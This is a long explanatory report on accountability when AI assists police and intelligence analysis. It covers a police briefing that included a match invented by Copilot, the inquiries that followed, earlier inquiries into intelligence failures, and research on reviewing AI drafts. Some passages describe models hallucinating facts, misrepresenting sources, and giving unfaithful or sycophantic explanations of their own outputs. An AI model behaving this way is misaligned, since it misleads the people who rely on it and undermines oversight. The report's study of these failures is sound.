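| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke connected only the West Ham match with Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee reported confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also originated in a Copilot query. It did not say how many of the claims in the table this covers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the report came from AI. At least one claim, the figure of 5,000 officers, seems to have had a human source. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, admitted that it was a "professional assumption". Two weeks earlier, the gold commander's letter had put the number at 2,000.

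All seven claims about Amsterdam made the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse than it was. The West Ham match is the one error that Copilot certainly produced, and the inspectorate's quotation from the report gives only the opponent, the competition and the date. Since those details don't make the fans look worse, this error was probably the least useful to the force's case.

### The checks that missed it

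The intelligence manager was in the best position to doubt that the match had happened. Guildford later told MPs that officers first searched the national system that football police use for reports on past matches and found nothing relevant. The news site JOE quotes him as saying they then "basically Googled". If that account is right, the empty result was a warning, because a European match in London less than two years earlier should have left some trace in the system. Checking West Ham's past results would have shown in a minute or two whether the match had taken place.

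The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that this use of Copilot was unauthorised. On 17 September an assistant chief constable told an independent ethics panel that the force already had a policy on who could use Copilot and for what, but was still working out what training staff needed. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, presents the panel's question as a warning that came weeks before the error reached the report. That is correct, but the search took place twelve days before the panel met.

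The silver commander had the result for seven weeks before the written report went out. A real match against West Ham would have been excellent evidence, because it would have shown how the same supporters behaved at an English ground. Anyone who had phoned the police in London to ask about the match would have learned that it never took place. Nothing in the published findings suggests that anyone did, and the claim survived partly because nobody tried to use it.

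As far as Cooke could tell, the report's approval came from "the most senior level of the force". This resembles the deputy under secretary's approval in the DHS procedure. The approval gave the report more authority, but whoever approved it evidently didn't check its claims against their sources.

Some of the report's material also bypassed the force's dedicated intelligence unit, and the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that the police had failed to validate everything they relied on. The unit might not have caught the error, because an intelligence manager had supplied the match. But a second person there would have had a reason to ask for the source, and a reviewer can find this sort of error by opening the source.

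The advisory group was the last check before the report took effect. Its chair had asked for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The Home Affairs Committee thought the group should have pressed harder, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record and the group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. Cooke was more sympathetic, because the police had sent more representatives than usual, of higher rank, and had argued so firmly that the group had little or no option but to agree. A local safety committee is also badly placed to audit an intelligence report, and it could reasonably assume that the police had done so.

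Two other bodies looked at the case but did not expose the problem. A national football policing unit reviewed the force's intelligence and decision-making, but its review is dated 21 October, before the written report was finished. The police and crime commissioner, the elected official who holds the force to account, had more information. On 1 December he read MPs long quotations from an official Dutch report that contradicted the force's account, and in the same session he said he was "satisfied" with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence.

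### How the errors came out

Journalists found the errors by asking the people the report was about. Somebody leaked the written report, and Cooke treated the leak as serious because the report contained sensitive intelligence that the force should have redacted. The Sunday Times took the report's claims to the Dutch police, who did not recognise some of them, and published the story on 23 November. This comparison was imperfect, as Cooke noted, because only part of the report came from the call with the Dutch police, but it was still a better test than any the force had applied. The JC had separately obtained official Dutch reports that contradicted the force.

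The next day the policing minister told the House of Commons that "we do not yet know the truth" about some of the article's statements, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Maccabi Tel Aviv FC* (2025). MPs on the Home Affairs Committee questioned Guildford on 1 December. He conceded that the West Ham claim was "completely wrong", blamed "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search was responsible. In remarks reported by The JC, he said the claim was one element in a document of eight or nine pages and the force stood by the document's "key tenets".

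He was more categorical on 6 January 2026, when he told the committee "We do not use AI" and attributed the match to a Google search. The chair asked whether that meant Google's AI function, and he replied that he had been told it was just a search. He had also told Cooke's inspectors that the force used no AI in preparing the report. Another interviewee contradicted him, calling the match "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a fluent but false statement from a model.

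Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter of 12 January. He wrote that he had learned about Copilot while the force was responding to the inspectorate. Radio Royal quotes his "profound apology" and his statement that his earlier belief was "honestly held". The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally, because nobody had told him. But it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because others in the force knew by 6 January and MPs had asked him specifically about AI five weeks earlier. His general denial was also hard to reconcile with the Copilot policy that his assistant chief constable had described to the ethics panel in September.

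Cooke's interim findings appeared on 14 January, and the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had no confidence in Guildford. Guildford announced his retirement within days. He received £57,800 when he left, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure Over Maccabi Tel Aviv* (2026). The JC reported that the acting chief constable, Scott Green, paused the use of Copilot across the force.

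### Five people, five allegations

The police misconduct watchdog, the IOPC, opened its own investigation on 19 January. The same day, the force voluntarily referred one senior officer and one staff member to it over the use of AI (IOPC, 2026). By late August, investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence, and the IOPC had notified five people that it was investigating their conduct (IOPC, 2026). Guildford was the only one of the five it named.

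| Person | Alleged failing | Possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Guildford, the former chief constable | Failed to ensure due diligence and the highest level of scrutiny over the briefing document | Gross misconduct |
| Senior officer who led the compiling of the briefing | Failed to ensure its accuracy and may have misrepresented some information; may also have mishandled sensitive intelligence | Gross misconduct |
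| Staff member who researched and compiled intelligence | Took inaccurate information from AI searches, then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings | Gross misconduct |
| Senior officer who oversaw the operation | Lacked diligence, including in engaging local Jewish communities, and showed a lack of impartiality towards Maccabi fans in communications | Misconduct |
| Another senior officer with an important planning role | Fell short in overseeing the briefing document and lacked balance in references to Maccabi supporters | Misconduct |

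These are allegations, and the IOPC has made no finding against any of the five. It stressed that the notices do not necessarily mean disciplinary proceedings will follow. No outcome appears to be public as of early December 2026.

Only the allegation against the staff member mentions AI, and it covers both the searches and what happened after them. The watchdog could have made the other four allegations about a report researched without AI. None of the published allegations concerns how the force introduced Copilot, or its decision to give staff access while it was still working out their training. An investigation into individual conduct may be the wrong way to examine those decisions.

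The inspectorate's final report, published on 4 September under Cooke's successor, Michelle Skeer, covers the wider system and mostly concerns safety at public events in general. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), it recommends that the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, extend its guidance on managing intelligence to cover AI. It also recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks around any intelligence product or risk assessment that AI helped to produce, and that members of safety advisory groups declare where they have used AI tools and always have a person verify the output. The verification rule would have caught the West Ham match if anyone had followed it, but an officer who doesn't know that a sentence came from Copilot can't declare it.

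### How much of this was Copilot's fault?

Cooke mainly blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks, and the Home Affairs Committee agreed. The force consulted the Dutch police but not the police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently. Those matches had been more peaceful, as Mahmood told the Commons in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). The force also recommended the ban before it had properly consulted Birmingham's Jewish community, some of whom might have challenged its picture of the fans. In its evidence to the group, the force concentrated on the danger from Maccabi's supporters, although it had intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves" against them.

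Several facts limit this explanation. The police first planned to accommodate the visitors, so they did not start out determined to exclude them. Both inquiries accepted that the risk of disorder was real, and neither found evidence that antisemitism motivated the recommendation. The largely accurate oral briefings might have led to the same advice even without the letter or the report.

The police's evidence got worse each time they were pressed for more, because by then they were defending a position. The accurate briefing came first, on 7 October. The exaggerated letter followed when the chair asked for a clearer rationale, and the much longer and less accurate report followed when the decision came under public attack. A model is most tempting under this kind of pressure, since it can supply a page of supporting detail within minutes. The committee doesn't reproduce the queries about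 Amsterdam, so it is unclear whether the slant came from Copilot or from the questions somebody asked it.

Without Copilot, the written report would probably have lacked the West Ham match and perhaps some of the claims about Amsterdam. It would still have contained the inflated number of officers, and Cooke would still have objected that the police consulted too narrowly. So the case is fairly weak evidence that AI made the police's judgment wrong.

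The case is stronger evidence that AI made the judgment harder to answer for. The person who wrote the force's letter learned that Copilot had been involved only eighteen weeks after the search. In that time the chief constable gave Parliament two different explanations, both wrong. A mistaken figure from a colleague's memory can also be hard to trace, but the colleague may recall where it came from. Here somebody knew the source, but that information didn't reach the person who had to account for the report.

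### From a football match to a national assessment

An American agency could easily lose track of a claim's origin in the same way. Suppose an assistant on the Karsovia desk asks a model when the country last tested a missile in winter and emails the answer to the analyst, who uses it in a background sentence. ICD 505's notice requirement might not help, because one sentence in a long paper hardly means that AI "substantially influenced" the whole. Requiring a reference beside the sentence would help more, because the analyst would have to cite a report for the test and would find that she had none.

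Bypassing the intelligence unit is also a realistic danger for agencies. They have more layers of review than a police force planning for a football match, but they shorten their procedures when an important reader is in a hurry, as they had to for the 2016 election assessment. The West Midlands report was likewise an urgent reply to a politically sensitive question, and the people who wrote it already had a conclusion to defend.

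Other features of the case are specific to the police. The silver commander both assessed the threat and recommended what to do about it, whereas American standards require analysts to stay independent of policy. ICD 203 would also have required the report's author to describe the quality of its sources. The advisory group had no intelligence staff of its own, while a national estimate goes to other agencies that hold their own files. These differences should make an invented event less likely to get through at an intelligence agency, though several agencies can share a mistake, as they did in the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

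Copilot also did not draft a key judgment, as far as anyone has shown. It supplied factual claims, and people decided how dangerous the fans were and what to recommend. We can therefore learn little from the case about whether an analyst can answer for a likelihood estimate proposed by a model.

The invented match was also unusually easy for outsiders to discover. Football results are public, the Dutch police were willing to talk to a newspaper, and somebody leaked the report within weeks. If the Karsovia paper cited a missile test that never happened, no journalist would see the claim, and the Karsovian army would be unlikely to answer questions about it. The agency would have to rely on the internal validation that West Midlands Police skipped. Classified papers may already contain similar errors that no outsider knows about, so one exposed case can't show how common they are.

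## Assigning responsibility after an intelligence failure

The errors in the West Midlands report came out because journalists asked questions. When a national assessment fails, events usually contradict it in public, and then a legislature, a head of government or an agency's own inspector orders a post-mortem. Whoever orders it also sets its terms, which strongly influence who can be blamed.

### Who orders an inquiry, and what it may read

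Three bodies investigated why the intelligence on Iraq's weapons had been wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee began its review in June 2003. In February 2004, President Bush created a commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, and the British government appointed a five-member committee led by Lord Butler, a retired head of the civil service.

The Senate committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people and received over 30,000 pages of documents, but the White House refused to show them the President's Daily Briefs on Iraq. Bush's WMD Commission did see those briefs. According to its *About the Commission*, it spent a year reviewing thousands of documents and conducting hundreds of interviews. However, the President hadn't authorised it to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. AFIO (2014), an association of former intelligence officers, recounts that some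 people had wanted Congress to charter the commission and give it subpoena power because they thought this would make it more independent of the executive branch.

A critic at the Carnegie Endowment complained that the commissioners had made political leaders look like "passive victims" of bad intelligence. They did give that impression, but their mandate had ruled out most of what they would have needed to show otherwise. Butler worked under a similar limit. The Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004) reproduces his statement that his terms covered the collection, assessment and use of intelligence but not the reasons for going to war. The Liberal Democrats had refused to take part because they thought the terms too narrow.

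### A wrong judgment or a badly made one

The Senate committee accepted that analysts can be completely right or completely wrong however careful they are. It left accuracy to the inspectors still searching Iraq. Its staff compared each judgment in the 2002 estimate with the reports the agencies had at the time and, as far as they could, ignored post-war discoveries until they had finished.

By that test, the statement that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons was badly made. The reports supported a suspicion that Iraq might have kept some, and the committee would have considered that suspicion reasonable even if it turned out to be wrong.

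The committee also traced a firm conclusion back to one weak clue. The estimate put Iraq's chemical stockpile at up to 500 tonnes, much of it added in the previous year. Analysts based this largely on an assessment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons around in the spring of 2002. They had based that assessment largely on the presence of a particular tanker truck, which they considered a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Each step was uncertain, but readers couldn't tell from the estimate how many steps there were.

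The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq made much the same distinction. It faulted analysts for letting their suspicion that Saddam Hussein still had weapons become a presumption, so that when Iraq said its aluminium tubes were for rockets, they treated the explanation as a cover story. It didn't fault them for the suspicion itself, or for missing decisions that only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about. It said the agencies should have been "less wrong", and franker about what they didn't know. In its letter to the President, the WMD Commission (2005) wrote that intelligence professionals had reported what they believed and "were simply wrong". The commission therefore cleared them of distorting the evidence but still faulted their analysis.

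### Blaming people or blaming the system

The Senate committee blamed analysts for the failures it found, but in every case it also blamed their superiors, from the immediate supervisor up to the Director of Central Intelligence, for not challenging assumptions. The committee learned that managers often approved papers without reading the raw reports behind them. Senior analysts' papers were often edited but not reviewed for substance.

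The WMD Commission concentrated on organisations. It took no testimony under oath and considered itself neither authorised nor equipped to blame individuals, particularly when they disputed the facts. The people involved disputed many of the facts in the case of Curveball, an informant who had invented his story about Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories. One division of the CIA had been warning about Curveball for months by early 2003, when Secretary of State Colin Powell was trying to remove weak claims from a speech to the United Nations, but Powell never heard about the warnings.

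Some officials who could have given a warning knew about Curveball's problems but not that the biological weapons case depended on him. Others knew how much the case depended on him but denied knowing about the problems. A few knew both and didn't pass the doubts on. The agency's most senior officials insisted that nobody had told them about the doubts, but others contradicted them.

The commissioners singled out three organisations, including the CIA's centre for weapons analysis, and recommended that the new Director of National Intelligence hold organisations accountable. In its published response, the administration listed that recommendation for further study.

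Butler's committee found that a dossier the British government published in September 2002 had omitted warnings about thin evidence. It also thought the government should not have issued the dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which was responsible for Britain's main intelligence assessments. But it called this a collective mistake, for which the Joint Intelligence Committee's chairman, John Scarlett, should not bear personal responsibility. According to Dawn, Butler told reporters, "No single individual was to blame." His committee found no culpable negligence, but it found that senior officials had overruled justified objections from a specialist, Brian Jones, and his staff, relying on an intelligence report that the specialists should have seen.

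The CIA's inspector general came closest to identifying responsible people, partly because Congress had asked whether any employees should answer for failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001. *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) applied a "reasonable person" test and an agency rule requiring "a reasonable level of professionalism, skill, and diligence". It found no misconduct and no broken laws.

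Investigators found that in early 2000 between 50 and 60 people read at least one of six cables about the travel of two al-Qaeda members who later took part in the September 11 attacks. The two men went on the State Department's watchlist only in late August 2001. Punishing any one of those readers would have been rather arbitrary, and the investigators attributed the failure to overwork, unclear responsibilities and mismanagement. But they wanted an accountability board to examine the two successive heads of the Counterterrorist Center, who had been in charge of the watchlisting programme. They wrote that, in general, systemic failure "should not absolve responsible officials".

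Accountability boards normally consist of top CIA officials, according to CBS News, but the inspector general wanted one made up of outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Plans No Discipline Over 9/11* reported that he had recommended reviews of at least a dozen officers. Porter Goss, the CIA director, declined, although he had been among the members of Congress who asked for the investigation. In *Statement on CIA Office of the Inspector General Report*, Goss (2005) argued that singling out these officers would discourage junior staff from taking risks. He added that the agency had been short of resources and that the investigators did not suggest any one person or group could have prevented the 9/11 attacks. His successor, Michael Hayden, found no reason to revisit the decision, according to a CIA (2007) statement.

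Goss had a point about officers who took on hard jobs with too few staff. His argument about prevention is weaker. The inspector general had asked whether people did their work reasonably well, and they could have failed to do so even if the attacks would have happened anyway. The Heritage Foundation's *CIA's Bad Show* complained of a "climate of impunity", and its writer knew of nobody the CIA had fired over 9/11 or Iraq.

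The best reason to blame the system is that replacing one overworked officer with another doesn't reduce the workload. But systems have managers, who have little incentive to fix them if nobody ever has to answer for the results, and that is the best reason to blame individuals. The inspector general addresses both concerns by looking past the person nearest the mistake to whoever could have changed the process. This is also a fairly good defence against the moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure.

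### What an investigator would need to see

The Iraq investigators could ask the people who drafted the estimate what they had meant. If a model drafted the Karsovia paper, an investigator would have to get much of that information from records, and the agency would have to have kept them. At a minimum they would include:

- **The model version and its settings.** A product name isn't enough, because the supplier may have replaced the underlying model several times since the paper came out.
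- **The instructions.** These include the analyst's request and any standing instructions that the agency or supplier added, which she may never have seen.
- **The material the model retrieved.** An investigator needs to know which of the forty reports reached the model, and whether it received each one in full or only a few passages.
- **The successive drafts, with times.** They would show whether "unlikely" was in the first draft or appeared after somebody asked for a firmer judgment.
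- **The human edits.** The log should identify who made each change and which reports that person had opened first.

ICD 505's rules on audits and traceability cover part of this list. The step-by-step record proposed in The Cipher Brief would go further because nobody could revise it afterwards, so an investigator could trace a failure to a particular decision about a particular source. The practitioners who proposed it admit that their methods do not yet have a long track record.

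### Why running the model again may not settle it

An investigator who gives the model the same instructions again may not get the same draft. A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is and usually picks among the likelier ones partly at random, so it may write "has put off" on one run and "has ruled out" on the next.

Operators can remove the randomness from a model's output by making it always choose the most probable word, a setting called greedy decoding. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, used this setting with six small open models and asked them 1,264 unchanged questions a second time. The models made the same choice every time. An agency that hosts its own model and has kept all the inputs might be able to reproduce a draft this way, though a two-page draft has many more points where a second run could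 diverge than a choice among a few options.

The agency often won't be able to recreate the conditions under which the model drafted the judgment. The supplier may have retired that version of the model, or the database may have gained new reports. Even with greedy decoding, processing many requests together can introduce tiny rounding differences that sometimes change which of two closely ranked words the model picks.

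Reruns can still help estimate how often a mistake occurs. If the model writes "has ruled out" in 60 of 100 reruns, almost any test before release should have caught the problem. If it does so once in 100, a test of 50 drafts would have missed it about 60 percent of the time, and the process owner has a much better excuse.

### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

The investigator could also ask the model why it wrote "has ruled out", but a model questioned months later normally has no memory of writing the draft. Its explanation would probably be plausible, but based on reading the text, much as a stranger's would be.

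Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the output. They can't observe that reasoning directly, so they use indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, which is why the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

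*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt a model's explanation of its own output. Models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, and asking for an explanation may itself change the answer. They may also give a coherent but misleading reason because the questioner seems to want it. An investigator who asks "Did you misread the source?" makes a yes more likely. The paper adds that, because models can answer differently each time, a single run isn't definitive evidence that an explanation is faithful.

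One way to test a model's explanation is to change the input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and explains that this seems generous. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's verdict, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. If the model instead repeats its remarks about generosity, the explanation is "a paper trail decoupled from the actual driver".

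Rastogi ran this kind of test on the reasons models give for rejecting an option. Each model read short profiles of several candidates (films, for example), chose one in answer to a question, and named something missing from the profile of one it had rejected. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

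In the first of three main comparisons, the missing fact changed the model's choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. When only one of them changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. So the stated reasons seemed to have some effect on the choice. But the result wasn't statistically significant with a different set of models, or when the original models had six options instead of four. Rastogi's strongest result, which was unrelated to the stated reason, was that an irrelevant sentence was more likely to change the choice when he added it to the profile the model had criticised than to one it hadn't mentioned. The models were much smaller than those an agency would use, so the percentages may not apply to larger models.

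In the Karsovia case, the investigator would do better to change the source report than to question the model. If the agency has kept the model version and the inputs, the investigator can make the source's wording clearer, rerun the draft a hundred times and see how often "very unlikely" becomes "unlikely". An analyst's later account of her reasons can be self-serving too, but she may have notes from the time and colleagues who remember what she said.

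### A misread report

Suppose the human source reports that the Karsovian president "has put off" testing until the trade talks end, which could be as early as January. The model drafts straight from the sources and writes that the president "has ruled out" a winter test. On that basis the key judgment becomes "very unlikely" instead of "unlikely". The White House leaves a missile-tracking ship in port. The talks end in January, and Karsovia tests a missile in February.

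The test alone doesn't prove that the judgment was badly made. Suppose a sound reading of the evidence would have put the chance of a test at 30 percent, and the misreading put it at 10 percent. A test is three times as likely if the higher figure is right, so an investigator who at first thought the two figures equally plausible should be 75 percent confident in the higher one after the test. The altered verb is far better evidence of bad work. Altering it would have been just as bad if Karsovia had not run a test, although nobody would then have ordered an inquiry.

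The records show what five parties knew, could have done and had a duty to do.

| Party | Knew | Could have done | Had a duty to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The source had been wrong about dates before | Opened the report, using ten of the 25 minutes she had for the draft | Represent the source accurately |
| Reviewer | A model had written the draft | Used one of her three checks on this sentence, instead of on two satellite photographs and a date | Check the sourcing before approving the paper |
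| Manager who doubled the number of drafts | The analyst had written in November that she could no longer open every cited report | Reduced the number, or let the model do less | Give the team enough time to meet the standards |
| Process owner | The new version had dropped qualifications in 6 of 200 test drafts | Warned the analysts, or kept the old version | Tell users about known faults |
| Supplier | Its own tests had shown the same fault | Told the agency | Disclose known defects, under this contract |

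The manager and the process owner deserve most of the blame. Each knew about a specific weakness and could have reduced the risk for every paper the team produced. If the manager says his superiors wanted more papers, the investigator should ask whether he passed on the November warning.

The analyst is also at fault, because she signed a claim about a source without reading what the source had said. Her warning to the manager reduces her share of the blame but doesn't remove it, since she could have told the reviewer that she hadn't checked the sentence. The reviewer had time for only three checks, but she should have used one on the main support for the key judgment. She is less to blame than the analyst, who knew the source's history.

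These shares of responsibility depend on the facts. If the analyst had said nothing in November, the manager could more plausibly claim that he thought 25 minutes was enough. If she'd had a whole day for the paper, most of the fault would be hers. The shares don't have to add up to a fixed total, because the manager's bad decision doesn't make the analyst's check any more thorough. The published allegations in the West Midlands case don't cover decisions like those of the manager and the process owner.

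### What a supplier can be held to

A company that supplies an AI model could borrow a defence from the Curveball case. The Defense Department's human intelligence service, which had distributed Curveball's reports, later described itself as merely a "conduit" for them. The WMD Commission rejected this because the service should have vetted its source. The software company could make the argument more convincingly, because it may never see the Karsovian reports and nobody has asked it to judge them. Its duties to the agency therefore come mostly from the contract.

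The standard federal terms for commercial purchases have long included a warranty that a product is fit for the purpose described in the contract. But they exclude liability for the wider consequences of a defect in a product the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Under those terms, the agency might get the drafting tool repaired or some of its money back, but no compensation for the ship that stayed in port. Intelligence agencies publish little about their contracts for such tools, so outsiders can't tell whether any make the vendor liable for more.

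A supplier is unlikely to promise that its model will never misread a report. It could more realistically promise to disclose known faults, give notice before changing the model, keep retired versions available for a few years and make its engineers available to investigators. These promises would be fairly easy to check. In the Karsovia case, the supplier broke its promise to disclose known faults. But the process owner already knew about the fault from her own tests, so the supplier can argue that its silence made no difference. That is a reasonable defence against paying damages, though the agency would still have good grounds to distrust the supplier.

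### Hindsight and defensive records

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. The WMD Commission called hindsight "an occupational hazard" of inquiries like its own. The CIA Office of Inspector General conceded that the significance of reports about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the 9/11 attacks, was easier to see afterwards.

Detailed logs could make this bias worse. Over a winter, the Karsovia desk might accumulate several hundred prompts, discarded drafts and reruns, and a few of the drafts would probably predict a test in February. An investigator who knows about the test can find those drafts in an afternoon, and they'll look like warnings that the analyst ignored. To be fair to her, the investigator should also count the discarded drafts that predicted tests in November, December and January.

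An agency could also give the Karsovia file and nine similar files to reviewers who don't know what happened, and ask them which judgments were badly made. If they open the source report and notice the altered verb, the criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. This would be hard to arrange after a famous failure, because everyone qualified to review the file would already know the outcome.

Analysts will also behave differently if they expect investigators to read their logs. They may write prompts that look good to an outsider and talk through their real reasoning in person, so the log would look complete but leave out the discussions an investigator most needed.

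CIA analysts had reason to be wary of trying to correct the agency's mistakes even without such logs. In late 2003 one analyst argued that Curveball had made up his reports. According to the WMD Commission, the analyst's office director accused him of "making waves" and being biased, and the agency later asked him to leave the weapons centre. A colleague who pressed for a reassessment of Iraq's chemical weapons had to leave too. The CIA didn't recall Curveball's reports until May 2004, although travel records had shown by January that he was not in Iraq when he claimed to have been at a biological weapons site.

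Yet the analyst on the Karsovia desk would probably be worse off without a log. Her best defence is her message from November and the record that she had 25 minutes for the draft. If the agency had kept neither, the investigator's only evidence would be the false sentence, the missile test and her name.

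## Changes to drafting and review that could catch more errors

A log might have protected the Karsovia analyst after the missile test, but it would not have caught the altered verb. Agencies could change how they draft and review papers to catch more errors before release. No public experiment seems to have tested these changes on real intelligence papers, so the evidence comes from studies of doctors, trainee teachers, engineers and paid volunteers.

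### Judging before the model does

The analyst could read the reports and write down her likelihood, with a few lines of reasons, before she opens the model's draft. If she has written "unlikely" and the draft has "very unlikely", she must explain the difference. This could catch badly judged likelihoods, and also omissions if she has read the reports that the draft leaves out. Writing the estimate takes five minutes, but the reading could take a day, which is the time managers hoped to save.

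Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, asked trainee teachers at a Chinese university to read about a classroom problem, then choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Some made their own choices before seeing an AI's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation first. When the recommendation was misleading, those who judged first got both choices right 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for those who saw it first. Those who judged first did about as well with the misleading advice as a group who had no AI. When the advice was good, those who judged first scored 65.2 percent and those who saw it first scored 66.2 percent. That gap could easily be chance, though the study was too small to rule out a real loss from judging first.

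In a trial with doctors, by contrast, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer did worse when the AI failed. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The AI's accuracy fell steadily, from 90 percent on the first ten recordings to zero on the last ten. On those last ten, participants who judged first ended up right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of those who judged first had not become less accurate, so they were giving up correct answers for wrong ones. The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96 percent accurate, and participants lost confidence in themselves sooner than they lost trust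 in the AI. Only six of the 48 reported, without prompting, that it had become less reliable. The last ten cases may exaggerate the problem because, unlike the earlier ones, they combined sound and picture from different recordings.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found little difference between having the AI answer first and having the clinician answer first. On written cases, the 70 clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when they did, compared with 75 percent for clinicians' unaided answers. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by about nine points. When clinicians pasted in their own answers with the case, those answers seemed to influence the model's analysis, which was supposed to be independent. An agency that adopts this change should therefore withhold the analyst's estimate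 from the model until the model has produced its own.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three interventions meant to make people think for themselves failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 participants' judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer may also make people stubborn. A small analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) controlled for whether each answer was right and found that each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 40 percent.

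Much may depend on how good the AI is. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) mathematically models engineers looking for hazards in a machine, using invented but plausible numbers. An engineer working alone finds 85 percent of the hazards, and the AI alone finds 65 percent. If the AI drafts a list first and the engineer reviews it, together they find only 68 percent, because the engineer spends most of the time verifying the list and hesitates to add to it. If the engineer goes first and the AI looks for gaps, they find 90 percent.

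The order reverses with a stronger AI. If the AI finds 95 percent on its own, the same formulas give about 95 percent when it drafts first and 92 percent when the engineer does. The crossover with the unaided engineer comes when the AI finds about 84 percent (Siddique prints 74, which doesn't follow from the formula). These figures leave out false alarms, but they fit two of the trials, since half of the advice in Yan's experiment was wrong, while Everett's model did at least as well as the clinicians. They don't fit the heart recordings, where the AI was failing and judging first still didn't help.

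The case for this change on accuracy alone is mixed. The better reason to adopt it is that the judgment would be the analyst's own, even if the model's estimate were just as good.

### Arguments without a recommendation

The model could also set out the evidence for and against a winter test and let the analyst decide how likely the test is, instead of giving her a finished judgment.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested two kinds of AI advice with 450 people in Germany, who had to report illegal posts on a mock social network and pick the law each post broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right law 74 percent of the time, against 46 percent for those who saw a single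 suggestion. This is a large effect, particularly since the two-sided display still gave the wrong law the strongest support.

When the AI was right, the two-sided group scored 82 percent and the single-suggestion group 87 percent. The researchers could show neither that the gap was real nor that it was negligible. If the gap is as large as measured, the single suggestion gives better results overall when the AI is wrong less than about one time in seven. The two-sided group also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds per decision instead of 204, and its written reasons were no better. That last result is discouraging for key judgments, because the adviser will want the reasons.

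In another experiment, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether word puzzles contained a particular theme, some of them with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who got a recommendation, people who only explored the evidence, and people with no AI. But a recommendation made people accept a theme on weaker evidence, and those who knew more about the task were just as susceptible. People who explored the evidence kept roughly the same standard as those without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation. If the same held for Karsovia, an analyst might be right equally often with either design but would agree to "unlikely" more readily if the model proposed it.

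In *Confirmation bias* (2025), researchers gave people AI-written guidelines for checking a language model's answers to difficult questions. The guidelines didn't help, and in the first wave of the study, people who had them did worse on all three main measures. Results on warnings conflict. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that explicit warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias, but *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which, according to its title, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

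### Signing claim by claim

The analyst could initial each sourced claim after opening the passage behind it, instead of signing once for the whole paper. This could catch mistakes that can be found by comparing the draft with a cited source, such as writing "has ruled out" where the source says "has put off". If each check took ten minutes, a draft with twelve sourced claims would take two hours to check. Software that opens the exact passage could shorten that time considerably. It might also make the checks better, since *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task from scratch.

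Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues built a tool of this sort and tested it on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA (*PaperTrail*, 2026). It split a model's answers into separate claims, matched them with the source papers, and marked unsupported claims and points the answers had left out. Participants edited two model-written texts, one with the tool and one with ordinary citations. With the tool, their trust in the model fell from 4.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but they changed no more of its text. They also found the tool harder to use than ordinary citations. The researchers measured how many words participants changed, but correcting one verb can matter more than rewriting a paragraph, so participants may have made better edits without making more of them. Still, the result suggests that people can become more suspicious of a draft without editing it much more.

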